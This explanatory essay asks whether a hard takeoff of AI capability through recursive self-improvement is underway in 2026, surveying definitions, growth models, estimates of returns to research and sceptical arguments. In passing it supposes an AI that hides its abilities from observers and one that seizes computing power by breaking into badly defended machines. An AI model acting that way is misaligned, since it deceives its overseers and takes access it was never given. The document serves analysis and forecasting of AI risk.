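# Is a hard takeoff of AI capability underway, and who gains from saying it is not?

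## What a hard takeoff is, and what would show that one is underway

A hard (or fast) takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it over days, months or at most about a year. In a soft (or slow) takeoff, AI covers the same distance over years and has large, visible effects on the world along the way. The usual explanation for both is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each round of progress comes faster than the last, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

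For decades, mostly philosophers and a small circle of bloggers discussed a hard takeoff. It became a practical dispute in 2026, as AI companies handed more of their own research to their models. Some researchers now think a takeoff has begun. Others think the term exaggerates ordinary engineering gains, and each side suspects the other of being motivated by money or regulation. Much of the dispute comes from the word "underway", which can refer to something almost nobody disputes or to something that would be the largest event in history.

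### How AI improves, and where the loop would close

Developers improve frontier models (the most capable models of their day) by adding to or improving four inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run a model. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones produce a more capable model from the same chips. Data was once mostly text from the internet, but developers now also buy simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks, such as a leveraged buyout with its documents and spreadsheets, and receives a score. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026) puts the industry that produces such data at $10 billion. The fourth input is research labour. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this labour into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines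 and overseeing the training run) and research proper (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next).

Labour matters most for a takeoff because AI can supply it directly. A language model cannot etch a chip, but it can write training code, and it may find a better algorithm or build better data along the way. A company that wants twice as many human researchers has to find and train them, but it can simply copy an AI that does the same work. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, puts the number of today's frontier researchers in the thousands and the AI workforce that could join them at the equivalent of millions. Those millions would have to share a limited stock of chips, which could seriously restrict how much they get done.

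*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an easy kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems, from a hard kind, in which a system rebuilds itself with its memories and goals intact. The 2026 debate is almost entirely about the easy kind, so the word "self" is misleading. One model only has to do much of the work of developing the next, without modifying itself, and the next has to be better at that work.

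### From Good to Christiano

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, stated the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) sets Good's passage beside the news of last November.

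Good's premises imply that each machine will be better than the one before, but not by how much, so his last step needs another premise. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the whole endless series would add up to only twice the first improvement. The missing premise is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this the proportionality thesis, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes it among a number of rival formulations.

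Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, turned Good's argument into one about speed. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) began with compound interest. A constant investment in a bond yields a return that grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor reinvests the returns, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). On this account, human brains have been the constant investment, and the same brains, working on a growing pool of knowledge, have produced roughly exponential progress. Yudkowsky thought the curve should change shape again once the improving technology replaces the brains. Either improvements soon stop yielding further improvements and the process peters out, or AI goes "FOOM". Anything in between, slow enough for people to follow, would need a law of diminishing returns tuned exactly right, and he called that narrow gap the soft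 takeoff keyhole.

A commenter under the post pointed out that the compound-interest equation gives a plain exponential at every value of m, quick or slow, so it gives no reason to expect a keyhole, and that Yudkowsky had not estimated m. This is a fair objection to the equation, but a weaker one to the idea behind it, that m would not stay fixed once the thing doing the research was itself improving. Another commenter asked how anyone who disclaims quantitative prediction, as Yudkowsky did, can rule out a takeoff of middling speed. He replied that one can estimate the size of the window an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without being able to say where the asteroid will go. That reply works only if one already agrees that the window for a middling takeoff is small.

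The same post describes jumps that do not depend on recursion. The transition from chimpanzee to human suggests that a few final changes to a mind's design can add a great deal of ability at once. An AI that is improving itself very slowly might gain far more computing power by renting it or by breaking into badly defended machines. Yudkowsky also expected a break, the real "FOOM", when an AI understands the theory of AI as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

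The economist Robin Hanson argued the other side in a long exchange of posts, which he and Yudkowsky later published together. Hanson saw human progress as a series of exponential phases, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, and expected AI to arrive as agriculture and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning reached that point much sooner than brain uploading, and other people took up the case for a gradual takeoff.

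Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion its best-known formula. As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter, summarises it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people, and later the AI itself, put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if going from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Usage has since loosened, and nearly everyone arguing about the matter in 2026 would call a six-month takeoff hard, though it would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

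The formula shows what a case for a fast takeoff must rest on, but it is of little use for prediction because Bostrom gave neither intelligence nor recalcitrance a unit. *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that Bostrom gave weak grounds for expecting speed. He expected low recalcitrance mainly because of "overhangs", stocks of hardware and written knowledge that better software could suddenly exploit, but these are one-off gains that may already have been used up. The rest of his case depends on optimisation power growing enormously, first because people put more effort into a promising project and then because the project drives its own improvement. Yudkowsky had already recast the whole question in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as one about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability one gets by using thinking ability to make more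 of it.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth, so that the definition would not depend on measuring intelligence. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is less than 3% a year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore bring faster world growth than any in modern history. It also implies that AI transforms the world earlier than a fast one would, while AI is still far from its peak.

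His main reason was that a somewhat worse version of any invention usually comes first and is already useful, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The definition has some historical support. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only in the millennium before 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point in the six thousand years before that. The figures for those periods are guesswork, but a fast takeoff would break a pattern that has apparently held for some five thousand years. Christiano nevertheless gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

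Yudkowsky did not accept economic output as the measure. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years without delaying a dangerous system in a laboratory, and an AI with reasons to hide its abilities may do so, in which case output stays flat until very late. A more practical problem is that Christiano's definition can settle a bet but can't give timely warning, because the world learns that a takeoff was fast only when output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it.

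### Three things that "hard" runs together

In 2008, Yudkowsky described AI advancing quickly, in jumps, and in one place. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, distinguishes it from timelines, which concern when powerful AI arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI next year with slow progress afterwards, or a long wait followed by rapid progress.

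A takeoff is discontinuous if its path has breaks in it. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, which introduces a later debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, describes the hard view as a phase change and the soft one as a continuous ramp without huge jumps. The atomic bomb is the standard example of a break, since no slightly worse bomb had levelled part of a city the year before. But a continuous path can still be very steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away. The essay reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that. People called this a slow takeoff because the curve is smooth. Judged by speed, though, it is hard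 if the clock starts at human level and soft if it starts at 20% of jobs, so people who agree on the whole curve can still disagree about what to call it.

Whether one project pulls away from the rest is a separate question from how fast AI improves. If one project's AI went from unremarkable to overwhelming in a weekend, its owner would have no competitors left. If several firms made the same rapid gains a few weeks apart, the world would change just as quickly, but no firm would be alone in the lead. A close race between companies is therefore good evidence against a runaway leader but weak evidence about speed. Yudkowsky left the question of a single leader to a separate post in 2008, and in 2013 he gave local and distributed intelligence explosions their own section.

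Here, "hard" means fast. A sudden break from the trend in capability or a leader pulling far ahead of its rivals would each make a hard takeoff more dangerous, but the definition requires neither.

### Five readings of "underway"

People who say that a takeoff is underway, or that recursive self-improvement has begun, may be making any of five claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

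| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI contributes to AI research | Company records in which AI writes code, runs experiments or proposes next steps | Researchers try it and discard most of what it produces |
| 2. Progress is faster than before | A measure chosen in advance climbs faster than it did in a stated earlier period | The old trend line still fits the new models |
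| 3. AI causes the speed-up | Extra speed remains after one subtracts the growth in compute, staff and data | Spending and hiring grew enough to explain the gain |
| 4. The loop sustains itself | The pace rises again with each generation of models while outside inputs hold steady | The pace settles at a new level, or falls back as improvements get harder to find |
| 5. Superintelligence is months away | AI takes over AI research entirely, and the next models beat experts across most fields soon after | The months pass, or people still have to choose the problems and judge the results |

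Hardly anyone disputes the first reading. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. But the first reading sets a low bar. Programmers have used software to build software since the 1950s, and AI has helped design AI for years. The first reading was already true in 2020, so it can't describe what is new in 2026.

The second reading requires a measure of progress and an earlier period to compare with. "Faster" might refer to scores on a set of tests, the length of task a model can finish, or how often companies release a new model, and one of these can speed up without the others. The relevant number is the acceleration factor, which is the current pace divided by the pace in the earlier period. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, recently put it at about two for Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*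 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

The third reading is harder to establish because it concerns cause rather than measurement. Companies took up AI tools over the same months in which they bought more chips, hired more people and paid for more data. Comparing the same laboratory with and without AI would help separate these effects, but no company is going to arrange that. METR's informed guess, from people who saw internal data, is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The case for the third reading depends on this guess much more than the case for the second does.

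The fourth reading is the one Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, Wen (2026) argues that repeated optimisation is recursive only if the gains make the system better at producing later gains. A program that tunes a model a thousand times does not qualify if it gets no better at tuning. Wen finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make the next update, but the studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The studies examined experimental systems, not a whole company with thousands of staff and AI in every part of its work, so they do not show what happens inside the leading laboratories.

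*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by a sceptic of the strong loop, breaks the requirement into three conditions that could be checked: the models must be able to keep improving themselves, each new model must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing its gains to friction. The essay grants that large and destabilising changes are coming but expects the third condition to fail, because more agents on one problem means more repetition and waste. It predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, proposes a similar test from the other side of the debate. He writes that self-improvement has no exact starting point, but has clearly begun in earnest once humans are increasingly out of the loop and progress is accelerating in a way that should carry it through what would previously have been many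 years of progress. Whether the loop can do that depends on how much improvement each extra unit of research effort yields, which economists have tried to estimate.

The fifth reading is a forecast, so no present measurement can establish it, but there are signposts. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, watch for what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI.

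The five readings are only partly nested. The third contains the first and the second, but the fourth and fifth can each be true without the other. A self-sustaining loop that takes three years per cycle would give a soft takeoff, and a sufficiently large purchase of computing power might produce superintelligence without much help from AI researchers. A hard takeoff in the usual sense needs the speed of the fifth reading, most likely driven by the loop in the fourth. Anyone who says a hard takeoff is underway is therefore making a prediction, because the definition includes how soon the rise will finish.

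### Three awkward cases

Suppose the length of task that models can handle has been doubling every eight months, and that after AI tools arrive it doubles every four months and stays at that pace. Task length then grows eightfold in a year, up from about 2.8-fold. This satisfies the second reading and, if the tools caused the speed-up, the third. It fails the fourth because the speed-up happened once and led to no further speed-up. In an extreme explosion, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so starting from eight months, any number of doublings would fit into sixteen months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes a middle class of curves that outrun any exponential but never become infinite in a finite time.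 A single doubling of the pace therefore leaves the question open, and one needs the next two or three measurements of the doubling time.

The second case is a jump that somebody buys. A company triples its computing power, its next model is much better than the trend predicted, and the charts bend upwards. The second reading is then true and the third false, because money caused the jump. But a bought jump can also start a loop of self-improvement. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already identified. If it got 10,000 times the computing power, and that made improvement only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine. He compared this to piling up uranium, which goes from harmless to critical simply because there is more of it.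 If the pace of improvement drops back once the company stops buying more computing power, the spending was sustaining it rather than a loop.

The older writers did not dwell on another feedback loop, which runs through customers and capital markets instead of through research. AI products earn revenue and attract investment, which pay for chips, which make better AI. This loop would show up as rapid growth in compute, and someone applying the third reading strictly would subtract that growth. Perhaps they should, but if the question is whether AI progress is feeding AI progress, subtracting it leaves out part of the answer.

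The last case is a smooth exponential that looks sudden from outside. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal prints a paper about some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, although the growth rate is the same. By the second reading, nothing happened in that later year. People living through it would still swear that a takeoff had begun, and in the sense of speed they would be right, since the AI went from below human level to far above it within twelve months. This case is the hardest to classify under the readings. A hard takeoff can happen without acceleration if steady growth is steep enough and passes through human level, so a feeling of suddenness is poor evidence that anything has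 accelerated.

### What people have actually claimed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In context, he was asserting the first reading, with some of the second and a hope of the fourth, though the line alone suggests at least the fourth. He cites scientists who say they are two or three times more productive than before AI, and expects existing tools to help create better ones. He says this is not the same as an AI autonomously updating its own code, and calls it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month only conditionally, and says the singularity "happens bit by bit", along one smooth curve. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared humanity past the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve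 itself", which combines his opening line with the later passage on self-improvement and leaves out his qualification.

The declarations of spring 2026 show the same gap between headline and content. *Hard takeoff*, a page of online notes, records an April video by the commentator Matthew Berman titled "Hard Takeoff has started". According to the notes, Berman asserts that AI systems now autonomously improve their own architectures and algorithms, potentially triggering an intelligence explosion. The title goes further than this claim, which treats the explosion as something that may still happen. The newsletter *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026) opens by saying that the Singularity is attracting regulators' attention as "the curves go vertical". Two sentences later it reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%,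 which implies that he does not think it has already happened.

More careful writers made weaker claims that same week. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) said recursive self-improvement "may already be underway" because new coding models can debug themselves, but added that humans were still in the loop. This fits the first reading, although it uses the name of the fourth. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, said both the evidence for self-improvement and the bottlenecks are real. He uses "Singularity" to mean economic growth so rapid that standard economic intuition breaks down. That is similar to Christiano's yardstick, and nobody has yet observed such growth.

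In its account from the middle of the year, Anthropic asserts that AI is already accelerating the development of AI, which is the third reading, but says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." Of the three futures it sketches (a stall, compounding gains with humans still setting the direction, and AI that builds its own successors), it thinks the second is the most likely on present evidence. In November, invertedpassion argued that a "crude form" of recursive improvement is already happening. The post describes AI speeding up the steps by which companies train models, which is also the third reading.

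The real disagreement is over the fourth. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues against the widespread belief that AI's growing skill at improving itself will bring on a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues now expect the explosion in 2027, but even they do not say it is happening today. They do say that AI has sped up AI research by more than they expected, though a sceptic could accept that and still predict that the gains will level off.

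The fifth reading reached the general press in the same month. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the defence publication Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz, who is more worried than most, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but puts the probability of an AI that can fully automate AI research by then at somewhat under 50%. He complains that some people now treat the possibility as the baseline.

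## When AI research done by AI would speed itself up

A loop of self-improvement sustains itself only if AI can do AI research, better AI does more of that research or does it better, more research yields better AI, and the gain from each round exceeds the rising difficulty of finding the next idea. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

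The first premise is already true in a weak form, since AI writes code and runs experiments at the leading companies. The second and third require more than people often assume. In a note from September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan listed six things that readers of company charts tend to treat as one: delegating tasks to AI, automating the tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He uses programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and ship moderately faster, but he sees no clear improvement for users. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If laboratories all consult the same few models, their ideas may grow more alike, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will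 hurt AI companies.

Good assumed the fourth premise without arguing for it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the philosophers who later defended Good's conclusion also gave too little support for their growth assumptions. That seems right about the older literature, but researchers have since borrowed a model from economics that expresses the fourth premise as a number they can try to estimate.

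### The growth model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth in which researchers produce ideas and new ideas get harder to find. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how recent work adapts it to AI. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms let the company run the same AI on half the chips, S has doubled. Let R be research effort. Software then grows at the rate

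g = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) captures what economists call stepping on toes. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the team usually less than doubles the pace. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the researchers to go twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) captures fishing out: researchers catch the easy ideas first. With β = 1, once S has doubled, the same team improves software at half its former rate.

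There is good evidence for fishing out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. These findings don't rule out an intelligence explosion, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about twenty times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, even though ideas became much harder to find.

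Denser chips did not do research on chips, however. AI can do research on AI, and this changes the model at one point. The amount of AI labour a company can put on research is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling S therefore doubles R. If R rises in proportion to S, the formula becomes

g ∝ S^(λ−β)

and growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which is to say only if r = λ/β is above 1. This r is the returns to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the software, which more than doubles the research workforce. Below 1, each round returns less than went into it.

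Human population growth may once have sped itself up in a similar way. Ord cites a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the very long run, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, which led to better techniques that could feed a larger population. This feedback weakened once greater wealth no longer led families to have more children. A company that copies its AI researchers doesn't face that limit, though it may face others.

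### What different values of r would look like

Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic. With λ = 1.2, g is proportional to S^0.2, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. The table counts time in units of the first doubling.

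| λ (β = 1) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 8.6 | 29 |
| 1 | the same | 10 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 | no limit |

If r is just above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first. At 1.05, software has to improve about a millionfold before the pace of progress doubles. For years, someone inside a company would see growth that is very close to exponential. At 0.95, the curve would look almost the same at first, but it would eventually slow down instead of exploding.

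The starting speed matters as much as r, and people often leave it out. Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year when humans do the research. If r is 1.2 and the loop begins at that pace, the infinite series of doublings takes almost eight years, which is a soft takeoff by any definition. If handing the research to AI first makes it ten times faster, the first doubling takes about five weeks and the whole series takes roughly nine months. With the same tenfold jump but an r of 0.7, there would still be nearly six doublings in the first year, compared with one from people alone. So an r below 1 rules out a runaway but not a very disruptive year. Ord makes a similar point about a steady tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

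The endless series should not be taken literally, because it treats improvement as continuous, while real improvements arrive in rounds that each take time. Ord expects progress to start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off. If he is right, a loop with r above 1 could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating long before software ran out of room to improve.

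The model also describes gains in efficiency rather than in intelligence itself. Ord calls its outcome a "labour explosion" because the amount of AI labour of a given quality multiplies. This makes the model conservative in one respect, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But unlimited labour of today's kind might fail at work that no algorithm can score, and Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on training against answers that a program can check.

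### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r, which Bloom and colleagues used, is to divide the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months while research effort doubles every 15, r is 1.25. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, discusses how much the estimate depends on whether effort is measured in money or people, and output in patents or productivity. The survey also cites two pooled analyses of earlier studies from across the economy. One found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, less sharply than Bloom and colleagues had found. The other found that returns diminish fairly strongly as more research is done at once.

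*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, reports that the same researchers found returns of around 1.25 for software across several fields, including computer vision and computer chess. An r of 1.25 is above the threshold, but the amount of acceleration depends on the two exponents separately. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25 but a difference of only 0.08. That difference determines how quickly growth speeds up, so each doubling would take about 5% less time than the last. With λ = 1.25 and β = 1, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 16% less time. *GATE*'s values are probably more realistic, because a λ above 1 would mean that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they get in one another's way. The model also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β, which is easily enough to put r on either side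 of 1.

The best-known forecast built on this foundation is Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start when AI can fully automate AI research and estimate the initial jump in speed, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, the distance between present software and the best possible, and r, which they put at about 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Running the model over such ranges, they thought it about 60% likely that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

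Davidson and Houlden use researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold gain in software would allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end with 30 million superintelligent AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. The range for r alone justifies their caution, since it includes values at which the feedback loop would fizzle out and values at which it would produce explosive growth.

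Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think the evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas lean the other way in a newer model, published in November and summarised by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As the chip example shows, the outcome depends on whether this cost rises faster than the AI workforce would, not just on whether it rises.

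The historical estimates all come from years in which human researchers also had more and more chips to experiment with, so some of the gain attributed to research effort may be due to the hardware. They also measure returns only at the levels of software reached so far. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about how the curve continues, measured returns over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns that are weak now can strengthen later. He still counts measured returns as evidence, but would also track whether they are rising or falling and how short companies can make each round of improvement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for collecting new evidence directly, because experts disagree widely about whether scarce ideas or scarce chips would block the loop. Estimates of 1.2 or 1.25 would mildly support an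 explosion if they were accurate, but the errors are so large that it is close to a coin toss whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The most specific sceptical claim of the autumn came from Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist whom few people would call a pessimist about technology. He does not dispute that AI helps to improve AI, but he questions whether even fully automated research would be enough to keep this loop going. Naam wrote in September that, on the best current data, the loop is some five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and that a runaway would require an even stronger one.

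*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) recaps the findings behind the claim. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test scores had led people to expect. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Keeping up the pace of progress has also taken steadily more resources, and Anthropic reports that more powerful AI was key to maintaining the present pace. Naam also calibrated a model of the software loop against measured gains and found the loop five to ten times weaker than it would need to be.

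The token figures show most clearly where Naam departs from the simple growth model. AI activity rose 124-fold, or about seven doublings, while experiments rose 1.6-fold, or about two-thirds of a doubling. Each doubling of AI activity therefore went with about a tenth of a doubling in experiments. The growth model assumes that research effort rises in step with AI labour. If it rises only with the tenth root of AI labour, the threshold for r moves from 1 to about 10, and an r of 1.25 falls short by a factor of roughly eight. This arithmetic is much cruder than Naam's calibration, so its agreement with his range may be luck. But it suggests that he and Davidson could both be right about how hard ideas are to find, and differ over how much research a given amount of AI gets done.

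The tenth-root pattern may not last. A count of experiments doesn't show whether they were larger or better chosen, and companies cannot run many more of them without more chips. The figures also come from a period when people still supervised the work. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, the job goes only ten times faster, however many tokens the AI uses. Without the person, the same AI could suddenly achieve far more. Naam replies that full autonomy would not eliminate diminishing returns. That is true, but data from half-automated laboratories are a poor guide to how strong they would be.

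In November, Naam (2026) strengthened the part of his case that concerns people with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons extrapolated from a capabilities index with those OpenAI and Google had reported for real work inside their companies, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while an internal OpenAI estimate works out to about twelve minutes. An AI that needs help every twelve minutes does not multiply the research workforce in the way assumed in the growth model. Naam adds that the gap widened between June and October.

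Naam calls his calibration tentative, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and says he could be the next to do so. Smith, who published the September essay on his blog, describes himself as agnostic and thinks the case rests on a lot of assumptions. In September Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but in November METR reported that it was accelerating at Anthropic, and that AI was probably the main cause. Naam can therefore no longer cite a lack of acceleration as evidence. His central estimate could still be right, because a one-off doubling of the pace is compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

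### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, disagrees with the sceptics. In an essay that Smith quotes, he points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes such rapid progress to having answers that a computer can check and thousands of rounds of practice, and argues that AI research allows both. If he is right, measurements of how much help AI needs today will go out of date quickly, as similar measurements in mathematics did.

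Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses an objection from Cindy Wu that improving a score is easy compared with defining a score worth improving. A system that optimises a poor measure learns to game it, and turning a vague goal into a good measure is most of the work. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training. Others could be how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that breakthroughs in AI tend to be general. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation and turned out to be good at almost everything else.

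He also has some evidence that AI researchers can improve training data without experts from other fields. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text, work that AI researchers do themselves. This supports the third premise, at least for pre-training. It supports the fourth less strongly, because researchers can measure progress very well and still find each further gain harder to get.

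Naam's October essay challenges a different part of the model. The workforce in an intelligence explosion would consist largely of copies, so much depends on λ. Naam concludes from the experiments so far that running many agents in parallel helps solve problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If λ is that low, β would have to be even lower to keep r above 1. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. A company can also avoid the problem by using better software to run each AI faster instead of running more of them, which the model does not represent well. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast does not duplicate anyone's work, and Patel estimates that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. The results on parallel agents are therefore evidence against an explosion that depends on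 the number of AIs, but much weaker evidence against one that depends on their speed, provided experiments can keep pace.

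## Computing power, experiments and other limits on the loop

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, studying results and arguing with colleagues. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, a project that used to take two weeks takes one. Output doubles, but AI coding can't raise it any further because there is no coding time left to save. The main objection to the loop, in its simplest form, is that research needs several inputs and AI labour replaces only some of them, so the others limit how fast research can go.

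The limit of two holds only if every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers can often trade one for the other, say by coding ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the more general case, in which AI does a share α of research tasks with unlimited compute and people do the rest:

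maximum output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is what the people would produce without AI, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If AI does half the tasks, the ceiling on output is twice L when σ is 0, as in the example, and four times L when σ is 0.5. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, those ceilings rise to 10 and 100 times L. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

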